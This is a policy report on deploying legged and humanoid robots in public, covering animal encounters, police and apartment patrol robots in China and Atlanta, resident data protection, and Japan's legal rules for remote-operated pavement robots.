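Traffic is the most serious danger when a boar flees. At 11 metres per second, a boar reaches a road 50 metres away in about four and a half seconds. Later in 2026, Enikos reported that five cars collided when drivers braked for a herd crossing Warsaw's southern ring road. Nobody was hurt and no robot was involved, but a robot could cause a similar crash by frightening boars onto a road. Its remote operator might see the boars leave the camera's view and think the encounter had ended safely.

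A boar can also run towards people. Someone standing 20 metres away in its path has less than two seconds to move. Boars that can't find a way out or have young with them may attack instead of fleeing.

Dogs are a more common problem on a pavement. A dog may bite the robot's leg and trap its muzzle in a moving knee, or lunge and pull its owner over. The lead is a hazard too, since it is thin enough for sensors to miss and can catch around the robot's legs. To make sure that a falling robot can't hit the dog, a stationary robot should be at least this far from the owner:

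distance = reach of the falling robot + length of the lead + one step by the owner

For the 1.3-metre humanoid, the distance is 4.3 metres with a two-metre lead and a one-metre step. A five-metre extending lead increases it to 7.3 metres, which is more than the width of most pavements, so the robot has to wait off the path.

A robot shouldn't hold a lead itself. Edward Warchocki's website lists walking dogs among its activities, according to the technology magazine Stuff. Suppose the lead pulls on a 35-kilogram robot's hand 0.8 metres above the ground, and its feet extend 10 centimetres in front of its centre of mass. The force needed to tip it forward is

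F = 35 × 9.81 × 0.10 / 0.8 ≈ 43 newtons

or about the weight of 4.4 kilograms. The robot can take a step to recover, but a medium-sized dog could easily pull harder than that several times in a row.

A horse may shy or bolt at an unfamiliar moving figure, throw its rider and run into traffic. The rider needs time to see the robot before the horse comes close, so the robot should stand still in plain view instead of stepping out from behind a parked van. Routes should avoid bridleways, riding schools and places where mounted police gather.

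Guide dogs need different treatment because they are working and their handlers may not know that a robot is there. A guide dog can lead its handler round a fixed obstacle, but a robot that keeps stepping aside may move into the path the dog has just chosen, so the robot should stop early, well to one side. The attendant should speak to the handler and never call or touch the dog.

### Why sensors may miss an animal

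Object-detection software learns from labelled examples. If most of those examples show upright people, the software may give an animal with a low, horizontal body a low confidence score or no label. It may also predict the animal's path as if it were a pedestrian's, although a boar can turn abruptly and run several times faster than a pedestrian.

Animals also take up little of the picture. If a camera's 480 rows of pixels cover a vertical angle of 60 degrees, an adult 1.7 metres tall fills about 77 rows at ten metres, but a dog 40 centimetres tall fills only 18. Grass or a parked bicycle can hide half of those rows, and a dark-coated animal is even harder to see in the dark. A thermal camera can help at night, but not when a hedge hides the animal.

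Software that stops the robot for any moving object would cover a boar, a dog and a rolling ball without having to identify them. It would also cause more unnecessary stops, which is acceptable on a route where animals are common. On such a route, the dummy test before each shift should also include a dog-sized dummy lying down and another pulled quickly across the robot's path.

Animals also make late detection more dangerous. The stop distances below use the delays given earlier in this report for a 1.3-metre robot walking at 0.5 metres per second, and assumed speeds for both animals.

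| Animal running towards the robot | Onboard stop | Remote operator's stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dog at 8 m/s | 7.1 m | 18.2 m |
| Boar at 11 m/s | 9.3 m | 24.4 m |

Slowing down when an animal comes within ten metres is enough for a calm dog but leaves almost no safety margin with a running boar. Where boars live, the robot should stop as soon as its sensors or operator detect one, at any distance.

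### Would animals keep running away?

The Warsaw clip is weak evidence that humanoids repel boars. It shows one group on one occasion, and the makers chose which clip to publish. Even without that selection, one success in one attempt would show only that the true success rate is at least 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty successes in 20 independent attempts would raise that lower limit to about 86 per cent.

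The clip also does not show what frightened the boars. It might have been the robot's shape, its shouting or the fact that something ran at them. A person with a loud voice might have frightened them just as well, and could also have watched the road.

Repeated chases may also lose their effect through habituation, in which an animal stops reacting to something that never harms it. Warsaw's boars have already largely lost their fear of people. Several generations were born in the city, where they get food from bins and residents, according to La Posta Comodorense. They could get used to a robot in the same way, and food would give them a reason to come back. A robot that made physical contact to keep them afraid would injure animals and might provoke an attack.

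A city that wants to test a robot as a deterrent should compare similar sites over several months, some with the robot, some with a forester on foot and some with neither. Cameras can record how soon the boars return and where they go, since fewer sightings at one car park mean little if sightings rise at the next housing estate. The trial should also count road crossings and treat the method as a failure if it clears a playground by driving boars into traffic.

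Pets need a separate trial because a street robot, unlike a deterrent, is supposed to leave animals calm. A company could invite owners to bring 60 dogs of different sizes, on leads and behind a barrier, and have a veterinary behaviour specialist record which ones freeze, bark or lunge as the robot passes. Even if none of the 60 lunge, the true rate could still be 5 per cent, which would mean two lunges a day on a route where the robot meets 40 dogs a day.

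### Is a robot kinder than culling?

The argument for the robot is that it can at least drive boars away without killing them. In Warsaw that spring, four sows and 12 piglets came to a playground in Bemowo on 30 March, and seven adult boars entered a housing complex in Mokotów on 5 April. Foresters killed boars in front of residents in both places and later apologised, European Pravda reported. Three days after the robot's clip appeared, opponents of the cull protested outside city hall.

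A robot saves a boar only if it drives the animal away when the foresters would have failed to. Mayor Rafał Trzaskowski said that the city has no choice when boars enter playgrounds. In an enclosed courtyard, a robot has the same problem as a forester, the lack of a safe exit, and it is worse at judging the animals' behaviour.

Chasing boars also doesn't reduce their population. The city killed 1,876 boars between 2022 and August 2026 without significantly reducing their numbers, according to La Posta Comodorense. A sow can have four to ten young, according to Enikos. A robot that moved boars from one street to the next would not change the pressure to cull them.

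Traffic further weakens the claim that chasing boars away is kind. Vehicles killed 341 boars in Warsaw in 2025, nearly three-quarters as many as the cull did. If a chase pushes boars onto a road, some may die there after a frightening run, and they may also injure a driver.

Opponents of culling have better alternatives than a robot. TVN24's *Odstrzał dzików bez limitu* reports that urban planner Robert Skrzypczyński objected to the city allowing unlimited killing without first trying other measures he and others had proposed. Securing bins and stopping residents from feeding boars would remove a reason for the animals to come. A robot could reasonably help by watching from a distance and alerting the foresters. Using one to drive boars away is defensible only if the foresters direct it and the boars have an open route to green space, with no people or roads in the way.

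### Rules for an encounter

The ordinary rules on when a human must step in still apply near animals, but the robot should stop sooner, and the human should take over while the robot is standing still. The distances below are starting values for the 1.3-metre humanoid.

| Animal | Robot | Attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lead | Stops at least 4.3 m from the owner, or leaves the path if the lead is longer or space is short | Lets the owner choose which side to pass |
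| Loose dog | Stops, lowers its arms and makes no sound | Asks the owner to call the dog, and doesn't grab it |
| Guide dog | Stops early and well to one side | Tells the handler where the robot is |
| Horse | Stops in plain view, at least 20 m away if possible | Asks the rider whether to wait or withdraw |
| Boar or other large wild animal | Stops as soon as anyone detects it | Keeps people back and calls the city's wildlife service |

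For any encounter, the operator should follow these steps:

1. Stop the robot and switch off gestures, music and automatic speech. A recorded warning meant for people may frighten an animal.
2. Take manual control, so that the robot doesn't resume its route when the animal briefly leaves the picture.
3. Check where the animal can go. If the robot is blocking the only exit, move it slowly aside, provided that this doesn't bring it closer to the animal.
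4. Never follow the animal, even to keep it on camera or to move it away from a playground.
5. Wait until the animal has gone and the attendant has checked the area, then restart at low speed.

Without an attendant, the remote operator may be unable to complete the third step, because an animal's escape route is often outside the camera's view. In that case, the robot should stay still while the operator calls someone to the site. A company that can't send anyone quickly shouldn't run a humanoid where boars or loose dogs are common.

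If a dog catches a paw or its muzzle in a joint, the attendant should stop the robot and hold it steady before anyone tries to free the dog, because cutting the power may make the robot fall on the dog. An injured person comes first, including an owner the dog has pulled over. The company should then help the owner reach a vet and exchange contact details, even if the injury looks minor.

Nobody should approach an injured wild animal. The operator should report its location to the wildlife service, and call the police at once if the animal has run into traffic. Staff should also report an animal that fled without visible injury, and save the video recorded before the robot stopped, because it may show what frightened the animal.

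## Patrols, policing and the recording of residents

A patrol robot can harm people without touching them. If its software mistakes a tenant for a burglar or a dark helmet for a bare head, the person involved may face an order to leave, a police visit or a fine. The operating company therefore has to settle which decisions about people the robot may make, which a human must make, and what happens to the pictures it takes.

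### From detection to an officer's decision in Hangzhou

On 1 May 2026, Hangzhou's traffic police put 15 robots on duty around West Lake and at busy junctions. The robots roll on a four-wheel base, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), although press reports call them humanoids. The wheeled base makes them much less likely to fall than a walking robot. Each is 1.88 metres tall and weighs 98 kilograms. The local firm SUPCON Information developed them, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

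A case passes through four steps:

1. Cameras, radar and onboard software look for riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal.
2. The robot speaks to the person. In one example, it asked "the gentleman in black" to reverse behind the line, and he did.
3. If the person ignores three reminders, the robot records the violation and forwards it to the traffic police's early warning centre, as Global Times' *China’s first robot traffic police squad begins operations, highlighting tech-driven management* (2026) describes.
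4. An officer decides what to do with the file. The robot can't issue a fine or detain anyone.

Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, explains that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not to equipment. The fourth step therefore keeps the scheme legal, and also gives someone a chance to catch a mistake.

The robot warns a person three times in public, without anyone approving the warnings, before an officer sees a file. SUPCON's Cao Hui told Reuters that the robots move between preset positions without remote control from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., while police teams can monitor and dispatch them through a central platform. Neither SUPCON nor the police have said how many people watch that platform or whether they can cancel a wrong warning.

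The first version of the robots could watch only one direction at a junction. The police have since upgraded them to turn towards the traffic, according to LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). This removes blind spots, but it also puts more passers-by in view of the cameras.

### What the published figures leave out

SUPCON claims that its robots recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but it does not explain how it measured this. The method matters because a system with 95 per cent accuracy can still be wrong in half of its warnings. If 1,000 riders pass a junction, 50 of them without helmets, and the software judges 95 per cent of each group correctly, it flags about 48 of the 50 riders without helmets and about 48 of the 950 who are wearing them.

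Three reminders may not filter out such errors, because low sun or an unusual helmet can cause the same camera error each time. Cao acknowledged that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors.

The number of warnings is also hard to interpret:

| Published | Source of the figure | Total since 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | People's Daily | more than 25,000 warnings |
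| 20 August | SUPCON | more than 170,000 warnings |
| 20 September | Hangzhou police | more than 230,000 violations discouraged |

Warnings rose from an average of about 440 a day before late June to about 2,600 a day in the following eight weeks. Nobody has explained the increase, but the robots may have worked longer hours or the software may have become more sensitive. People's Daily also counted 647.7 hours of service by late June. If that is the total for all 15 robots, each worked about 45 minutes a day, although Global Times reported that they can run for eight or nine hours.

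SUPCON says the robots have helped reduce the monthly number of helmetless riders and vehicles crossing the stop line by more than 40 per cent. The police say pressure on officers has fallen by 30 to 50 per cent during peak hours at major junctions. Reuters could not verify SUPCON's figures, and the traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. Phonandroid's *Ces robots humanoïdes règlent la circulation en Chine* reports that no independent study has tested the detection and that it is not known how many files lead to a penalty.

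The police could publish the share of files that officers reject, which is the most useful missing figure. That share is informative only if officers see the video from before and after the alleged violation. If they see only a still picture labelled "no helmet", they may just agree with the label. Supervisors can test for this by including files they know to be wrong.

### Other police deployments

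Shanghai's traffic police tested two humanoids near the World Expo exhibition hall in July 2026. According to the Shanghai city government's *新型交管机器人亮相申城* (2026), the robots recognise traffic lights with their cameras, direct vehicles and speak to people who break the rules. Hangzhou's robots receive the signal directly from the traffic-light system, which is safer because a camera can misread a light in glare. If a robot's gesture contradicts the lights, somebody nearby must be able to stop it at once.

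In a separate street-enforcement trial in Shanghai, a drone detected a shopkeeper's violation and alerted officers and a humanoid robot made by AgiBot. The officers judged the case and enforced the rules, while the robot explained the law and answered questions, according to Global Times (2026). AgiBot praised the robot's "objective expression" but gave no error rate for its legal answers. A shopkeeper who hears a robot explain the law beside two officers will probably take its answer as official, so the officers have to listen and correct any mistakes.

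In the Bantian area of Shenzhen, a police station uses humanoids, quadrupeds, wheeled robots, drones and driverless patrol cars. Commanders watch live pictures on a large screen and give orders, according to Shenzhen News' *坂田机器人警务站正式投用* (2026). Police also use the machines to look for "abnormal behaviour", which they have not defined publicly. An officer can check a picture to see whether a rider is wearing a helmet, but the software may classify waiting in a doorway for an hour as abnormal even when the person is doing nothing wrong.

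Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots join traffic police at China’s Hangzhou Marathon* (2026) describes a 178-centimetre humanoid that worked at four locations on 1 November. The robot followed predetermined routes, watched areas beyond the reach of fixed cameras and broadcast warnings. Its maker, DEEP Robotics, rates it IP66, which means dust and strong jets of water can't get inside. The rating doesn't cover whether the robot keeps its footing on wet paving or recognises people through drops on the lens.

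Singapore plans to deploy humanoids alongside officers by 2028, mainly away from the street. Sun (2026), in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, lists uses in chemical leaks, investigations after explosions and searches of prison cells. Second Minister for Home Affairs Edwin Tong said officers would keep the work that needs empathy, judgement and leadership. The cell searches need rules about recording even though no member of the public is present, because prisoners, like tenants, can't walk away from a robot.

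| Deployment | Robot's part | Human's part | Missing from public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou traffic squad | Detects, warns and sends files | Decides on each file | False warnings, rejected files, staff on the platform |
| Shanghai traffic pilot | Directs traffic and warns | Enforces the law | Misread lights, who can take control |
| Shanghai street enforcement | Explains the rules | Judges and enforces | Wrong legal answers |
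| Bantian police station | Patrols and flags behaviour | Watches the screen and gives orders | Definition of "abnormal", false alarms, robots per operator |
| Hangzhou Marathon | Patrols and warns | Works alongside the robot | Remote interventions |
| Singapore, from 2028 | Dangerous and routine work | Makes the judgements | How staff will supervise the robots |

These boundaries may change. Shanghai's police next want to use robots to support on-the-spot enforcement. Shenzhen may extend its use of robots to alcohol checkpoints and evidence collection, according to Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026). At a checkpoint, an officer should still decide which driver to stop and whether to demand a breath test, but a robot could hold out the breathalyser without taking over that authority.

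A human can also decide when recording starts. Officials in a Hangzhou subdistrict can remotely trigger a patrolling robot dog to film evidence after it detects a violation, according to Global Times' *Robot dog begins field patrol in Hangzhou, advancing AI powered urban governance* (2025). This could reduce the number of stored pictures of people who did nothing wrong, if the robot deletes the video it uses for detection.

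### Housing estates

A tenant who has to pass a robot between the car park and the front door can avoid it only by moving house, whereas a pedestrian who dislikes a robot at West Lake can take another street.

The largest known example is in Atlanta, where the startup Undaunted had 134 security units in apartment complexes by late October 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments* reported a fleet of 60 earlier that year. Undaunted doesn't name its robots' maker on the news pages that promote its patrols. The blogger Hunyar, a critic of the company, claims in *Flock-Connected RoboDogs* that it buys Unitree's Go2, but nobody has confirmed this.

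At the GE Lofts complex, one robot patrols inside the gate and another outside. Remote staff check alerts from the fixed cameras and send a robot if something looks suspicious. They can then talk to the person through the robot, try to calm the situation and call the authorities. Hypepotamus' *Undaunted, A New Startup From The Atlanta Ventures Studio, Takes on Security* quotes the company's promise that an operator will deter a would-be criminal "in under five minutes".

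Reports conflict over how much the operators steer the robots. Undaunted's founder, Bryan Dinner, told WSB-TV that humans control them. Infostart's *Robotkutya-zsaru éles bevetésen* (2026) reports that those at GE Lofts patrol by themselves for eight hours a day and that guards can take over. If each robot needed its own operator, Undaunted would need about 188 people working five shifts a week to run all 134 robots for eight hours every night. Landlords would benefit from asking how many robots each operator covers overnight.

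The remote guard's hardest decision is whether a person belongs in the area being patrolled. Someone trying car doors at night may be a thief or a tenant who has forgotten which car a friend lent them. WSB-TV's *Robotic ‘dog’ patrols metro Atlanta, helping stop crime before it happens* (2026) describes a video in which a robot told two teenagers looking into cars, "Move away! Get back!" and they ran. Unless someone is in danger, the guard should first ask whether the person needs help. An order to leave should come from a named human who can explain it, never from an automatic message.

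Pursuit is even riskier. Hoodline (2026) reported that in May 2026, after cameras showed two people breaking into vehicles at Columbia Crest Apartments, a robot followed them as they fled. Police arrived within minutes of the company's call. Dinner has promised never to put offensive weapons on the robots, but a person running from a robot can still fall or dash into traffic. The guard should use the fixed cameras to track people who flee and leave the chase to the police.

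### Who agrees to the patrols

Residents of GE Lofts chose the robots after repeated break-ins. At other complexes the landlord decides, as when Columbia Residential, a developer and owner, signed up for patrols at four of its properties, according to Urbanize Atlanta. Undaunted also deploys robots in affordable housing, where Dinner says some homes have stood empty because people felt unsafe. Tenants there may welcome the protection, but they are also the least able to move if they object to it.

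A landlord's signature permits the company to enter the property, but it doesn't show that tenants agree to be recorded. A clause in the lease is weak evidence of consent if tenants who refuse it lose the flat. A residents' vote is better evidence, but it doesn't show consent from visitors or from residents who voted against. The company can make the patrols less intrusive by keeping the robot away from ground-floor windows and play areas, blacking out windows in the video and leaving the microphone off until a conversation starts.

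City residents can put pressure on the police through elected politicians. New York leased a police robot dog in 2020 but cut the contract short after critics called it creepy and dystopian, according to Fortune (2023). Mayor Eric Adams brought the remote-controlled machine back in 2023 for dangerous situations such as hostage standoffs, and dismissed the earlier opposition as "a few loud people". Responding to such emergencies is a much narrower purpose than patrolling past people's homes every night. Tenants cannot vote out a landlord, so a landlord's contract for robot patrols should give them a way to complain and should end the patrols after a trial unless residents renew them.

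### The case for the patrols and the case against them

The police have one strong example of robot footage helping an investigation. In July 2026 a drive-by shooting at an apartment complex in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, killed a man and a 13-year-old boy. Officers asked Undaunted whether its robots had recorded anyone matching a description, and the company supplied a close-up of a face. DeKalb's police have confirmed that the partnership led to an arrest. A fixed camera high on a wall might not have captured the face as clearly. The case does not show that patrols prevent shootings.

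The evidence that the robots prevent crime is much weaker. The manager of one complex pointed to 99.5 per cent occupancy, and a tenant there said she felt safer and no longer heard gunshots. But the manager gave no occupancy rate from before the robots arrived, and the complex also has conventional security. Landlords tend to buy robots after an unusually bad spell, as at GE Lofts, and break-ins often fall after such a spell anyway. The numbers are also small. If an estate has six break-ins one year and three the next, a drop at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

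A fair test would compare crime on several estates with robots and several similar estates without them, before and after the patrols start. It should also count crimes on neighbouring streets, since thieves may just have moved there. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Undaunted's robots.

Landlords also argue that patrols are cheap and keep guards out of danger. FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex* reports a claim that one such system costs about a third as much as other AI technologies. A landlord can't use that figure to compare the system's cost with that of a human guard or better lighting.

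Councilman Antonio Lewis, who supports the robot at that complex, said "you're always gonna feel like Beth is everywhere". He thinks this feeling deters crime, but the robot's critics consider it harmful. According to Hoodline (2026), civil-liberties experts told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such machines are a "powerful bundle of surveillance technologies" that can also watch people who are not committing crimes. A University of Michigan memo (2024) raises the same concern about police robot dogs serving as mobile cameras and recommends policies to limit their use.

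The DeKalb case itself is the critics' best evidence. The robot's close-up was available because the company had kept pictures of people near the complex and could search them by description. Most people in such a collection have nothing to do with a crime. The arrest is a good argument for letting police request specific footage in a murder case, but it doesn't justify keeping everyone's pictures indefinitely or opening them for minor complaints.

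### What the robot records and who sees it

A patrol robot typically produces three kinds of data. Cameras and microphones capture faces, voices and number plates. LiDAR and position data show where the robot went and can map the inside of a courtyard. Telemetry is the robot's automatic reporting on its own condition, such as its battery charge and joint temperature. Telemetry reveals little about residents by itself, but combined with times and positions it shows when a car park is unguarded.

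In Atlanta, Undaunted's remote staff see live video from the robots. DeKalb's police can also open live video and sound in their Real-Time Crime Center during "qualifying" calls, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026). The apartment communities own the robots. The police state that they don't monitor them continuously and that department policy and audits govern access. These limits are sensible, but residents need to know which calls qualify, because officers could listen in on a party if noise complaints do.

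The operators promise "limited data retention" without saying how many days, and nobody has published what data, if any, the robot's maker receives. Retention matters because recordings from many days together show a person's routine. If a tenant comes home past the robot every night, a company that keeps video for 30 days has 30 records of when that person returned and with whom, compared with seven if it keeps video for a week.

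### The Polish dispute over a Chinese-made robot

Fears that robots send data to their makers led to a political dispute in Poland in August 2026. Edward Warchocki, the G1 robot from the Warsaw boar chase, had visited parliament and government offices, and then appeared in a video filmed in a naval port to promote the Armed Forces Day parade. After criticism online, the video disappeared from the navy's accounts, WP Wiadomości reported.

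*"Edek" patrzy i słucha*, an opinion article (Dąbrowska-Pieczyńska, 2026), quotes a defence journalist who asked why the military keeps Chinese cars out of its bases but lets in a Chinese robot for a few clicks. The article cites the Guardian's reporting that Unitree has links to the Chinese military and is on a Pentagon blacklist, and concludes that the potential damage has been done. The location is unclear because the article names both Świnoujście and Gdynia.

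Nobody disputes that the robot carried cameras into a sensitive place. It came from a company that the critics distrust, and researchers had already found security flaws in that model. These facts don't show that this robot sent pictures or sound from the port to China, and the critics presented no record of such a transfer. The deputy defence minister's complaint that someone had lacked caution doesn't depend on whether a transfer took place. A naval base can reasonably refuse any networked camera whose data traffic it hasn't checked, whichever country the camera comes from.

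An operating company can check what data a robot sends out by routing all its connections through the company's own gateway for several days and recording the destinations and amounts. The company can measure the amount even if the data is encrypted. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second is about 2.25 gigabytes, so a robot that sends only a few megabytes a day isn't streaming its cameras. Speech is harder to rule out, because an hour at 16 kilobits per second takes only about 7 megabytes, and a written transcript takes far less. The test should continue after the patrol, since the robot could store data and upload it later. It should also include a conversation with the robot, because the robot may send speech to a separate software supplier. If the company still can't explain the traffic, the robot shouldn't enter a base, a parliament or a housing estate.

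### Data-protection duties

The duties in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are a useful guide even for a company outside Europe. Police forces in the EU follow a separate directive when they investigate crime, but a landlord or security firm normally falls under the GDPR. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires prominent signs where cameras record public places, and limits use of the images to public security unless people separately consent to another use.

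The retention periods and other figures below are proposals, not legal limits.

| Duty | What it means for a patrol robot |
|---|---|
| Purpose | State one aim, such as preventing car break-ins. Don't use the video to check on late rent, pets or overnight guests, or to train software, without a separate legal basis. |
| Notice | Put signs at every entrance, before people come into view, naming the company, the purpose, the retention period and a contact. Tell residents directly when sound recording or police access changes. |
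| Impact assessment | Before the first patrol, list who could suffer, test whether lights or fixed cameras would do the job, and record how the company will reduce each risk. |
| Retention | Delete routine video after seven days. Keep a marked clip only for a recorded incident, with a date for review. |
| Access | Give each guard and officer a personal account. Log who watched, when, for how long and why, and have someone outside the patrol team review the log every month. |

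The GDPR requires an impact assessment for large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas. A single robot in a private courtyard may fall below that threshold, but the company should do an assessment anyway, because the people the robot records have so little choice about being recorded. The assessment should consider misuse by insiders as well as hackers. For example, a guard could use the robot to find out when a former partner comes home.

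Keeping footage for seven days would be too short if the police learned of a crime later, so they need a quick way to have specific footage preserved. The request should name the incident, place and period, and an officer should follow it with whatever legal authority local law requires. If police can watch live video, the company should record the number of the call that justified each viewing and tell residents each month how often police watched.

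Residents also have a right to see their own data. Under the GDPR a company normally has one month to answer a request, which is longer than it would keep the video, so it must save the relevant clip as soon as the request arrives. It must also blur other people before handing the clip over. A tenant whom a guard has wrongly ordered out of the car park will need that recording to make a complaint.

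## Legal permission and the duties of the remote operator

Legislators wrote most rules for pavement robots with wheeled delivery machines in mind, so a company with a legged robot has to find out whether they cover the robot. If they don't, there may be no ban on the robot but also no authority that can approve it. This happened in Japan, which has detailed rules for wheeled robots and has publicly debated what to do about walking ones.

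### Japan's remote-operated small vehicles

Since 1 April 2023, small remote-controlled robots in Japan have been able to use pavements under much the same traffic rules as pedestrians, according to the economy ministry's *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*. The law calls these robots remote-operated small vehicles. The operating company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission at least a week before the robot starts. Kagoshima's police (2023) explain in *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* that notice is required because the person in control isn't beside the robot, so officers need to know in advance where that person works and whom to call.

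An instruction from Shimane's police (2024), *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について*, sets out the limits. The machine may be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, not counting sensors and cameras. It must run on electricity, have no sharp projections and be unable to exceed 6 km/h. Few of the robots described earlier would meet these limits:

| Machine | Size | Top speed | Within the size and speed limits? |
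|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 110 cm long, 61 cm high | 5.8 km/h | Yes |
| Go2 | 70 cm long, 40 cm high | about 18 km/h | Only if the maker limits its speed |
| G1 | 132 cm tall | 7.2 km/h | No, too tall and too fast |
| H1 | about 180 cm tall | 11.9 km/h | No, too tall and too fast |
| H2 Plus | 182 cm tall | none stated | No, too tall |

Japan's rule on emergency stops fits legged robots badly. It requires a clearly visible button that people can easily press from the front and the back, but Spot's button is only at the rear. The button must also stop the motor immediately. This is a category 0 stop, which can make a standing robot collapse. If Japan extends the rule to legged robots, it should allow a category 1 stop, in which the robot sits down before its motors stop.

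Under the law, a robot is remotely operated only if its operator can move it forwards and backwards, turn it, change its speed and stop it, so a remote pause button alone isn't enough. Onboard software may help to avoid collisions, but a machine that runs a fixed program and nobody can steer doesn't qualify. An attendant who stays close enough to stop the robot at once, generally within a metre or two, counts as a pedestrian and doesn't have to submit a notification.

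With the notification, the company files proof of identity or registration, a sketch map and evidence of how the machine is built and performs. Osaka's police, in *遠隔操作型小型車の届出要領について*, accept a certificate from a body such as the Robot Delivery Association. Shimane's police also accept the maker's specifications, because they use the papers to know what will be on the road, not to judge whether it is safe. A notification number on a robot therefore doesn't mean that the police have tested it. Tokyo's police (2023) explain in their leaflet *遠隔操作型小型車って「どんなもの」？* that the robot must display the number and an official sign.

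### How six walking robots were kept off the pavement

The research institute AIST invited companies to run autonomous robots on public paths in Tokyo's Odaiba district from October 2025 to March 2026. Sasaki, an AIST researcher, reports in *歩道走行型ロボットの社会実装に向けた公道実証実験の推進* that companies entered 16 wheeled and six legged robots, but only the wheeled ones ran. The organisers counted more than 100 outings, treating each day a robot ran as one outing.

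Sasaki told a government deregulation panel what had gone wrong, according to its minutes, *デジタル・ＡＩワーキング・グループ（第９回）議事録* (2026). The local police station first thought an ordinary road-use permit would do. Tokyo's police headquarters then asked which class of vehicle the quadrupeds belonged to. The regional transport office replied that they were not vehicles and invited the organisers to propose a class. The organisers proposed treating the robots as remote-operated small vehicles with legs, but the office said it had no precedent and couldn't decide. Because the robots had no class, the police refused permission. The organisers' remaining options were to fit the robots with wheels or separate them from the public.

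Sasaki pointed out that no rule banned the quadrupeds. She also argued that a legged robot within the size and speed limits for a small vehicle should qualify as one, because the definition doesn't mention wheels. Her reading is reasonable for size and speed, but she doesn't address the emergency stop, which can make a legged robot fall.

The ministries disagree about the default legal status of walking robots. According to the transport ministry's *歩行型ロボットの公道実証実験について* (2026), any robot that traffic law doesn't treat like a pedestrian is a road vehicle. A ministry official told the panel that this also applies to a walking robot while its status is undecided. A robot dog would then count as a car or a moped, depending on its size. However, the ministry can relax the technical standards for a trial if the organisers take other precautions, such as a speed limit, a fixed route and an emergency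 stop button.

Japan's police have let quadrupeds onto public roads for trials, but only with cones or similar barriers to keep the public away. *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験の取扱いについて* (National Police Agency, 2026) describes two security trials in Aichi Prefecture in 2024. In February, a trial at the region's international airport tested a Spot robot's autonomous walking and its use of a pedestrian crossing. People also walked with the robot, holding a rope around it on all four sides. In November, staff in Nagoya steered a robot along a pavement by hand.

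Companies and researchers told the panel that they learn too little from such trials, because the robots are meant to share space with people and barriers prevent the close passes and sudden movements that the software has to handle. The police answered that nobody had shown how the robots could move safely among pedestrians. The airport robot's manual was written on the assumption that the robot would operate in restricted areas, with no people present when it moved autonomously.

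That manual strongly supports the police's position, because a company can hardly ask a city to accept a use that the maker hasn't provided for. The police agency said it could issue permits in stages, first with the robot separated from people and then without separation, once there is objective evidence that the robot is safe among people. A trial behind barriers can't produce that evidence, because it keeps people away from the robot. A company could gather it in a closed yard with volunteers, using the approach trials and dummy tests described earlier.

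The agency also told the panel that its current criteria cover walking robots but may not be sufficient, and that it would work on clearer ones. For robots close to a small vehicle in size and speed, it wants to avoid large differences from the existing rules. Panel member Izumi Hayashi asked for criteria that don't depend on how a robot moves, since future robots might combine wheels and legs or crawl like a snake. As of April 2026, it was therefore unclear whether legged robots qualified for the notification system, but the trial permit was available for them.

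### What Japanese law asks of the person in control

Remote operators must handle the controls reliably and move the robot at a speed and in a way that endangers nobody. Shimane's police compare this to a driver's duty to drive safely. Their instruction gives officers examples of what to look for:

| Situation | What an officer can order |
|---|---|
| The robot is in a pedestrian's way | Move it aside, or wait until the person has passed |
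| It uses sound or lights to make pedestrians give way | Stop the sound or lights |
| It is stuck on a crossing | Finish crossing or turn back |
| It is less than 50 cm high and hard to see | Make it visible from all sides |
| It walks on ice or snow without protection against slipping | Add protection, or wait for safer conditions |
| The operator is holding a phone to talk or watching unrelated pictures | End the call or look away from the pictures |
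| The operator is listening to music and can't hear the street | Restore the sound from the street |
| The operator has been drinking | Hand over to a colleague who is fit to operate |

The rule on sounds and lights allows a robot to give information, such as announcing its position to a blind pedestrian, but not to beep until people step aside. The company should check each recorded message for this difference. The Go2 would need something like a flag to meet the height rule.

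An officer who can't find the operator on the street can telephone them or speak to them through the robot. An operator who disobeys a specific instruction commits an offence. Officers can also stop or move the robot themselves, so the company should show them how to do this without making it fall.

The company is also responsible for its operators' violations, even if they work for a contractor. The police can order it to keep its robots off the road until it has fixed the problem. They can also inspect its offices and demand control and communication logs, which would be harder if the control room were abroad.

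Shimane's instruction sets no maximum number of robots per operator. The company has to report how many it intends to assign to each operator, how it trains operators, what the robot does when the connection is slow or fails, and how it can establish afterwards who was in control. Officers are also supposed to check that operators can fulfil their duties at all times. A company would find that hard to show if its robots keep walking while they wait for a shared operator.

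The criteria for trial permits also require that the operator be able to perceive the robot's surroundings and path, through pictures and sound, about as well as an ordinary pedestrian could. A robot without microphones would fail, and so might one whose camera can't show a small dog at its feet. The operator normally needs full manual control, but for a supervised autonomous robot, control of the brakes can be enough if the robot's size and abilities and the local traffic make that safe. On a legged robot, control of the brakes would have to mean the ability to bring it to a safe stop.

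### Rules in other countries

The table compares Japan's two routes with rules elsewhere. The entries for South Korea and Virginia describe laws passed in 2023 and 2017, so a company should check both for later amendments.

| Regime | Who may operate | Remote supervision | Speed | Stop control | Insurance | Accident duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
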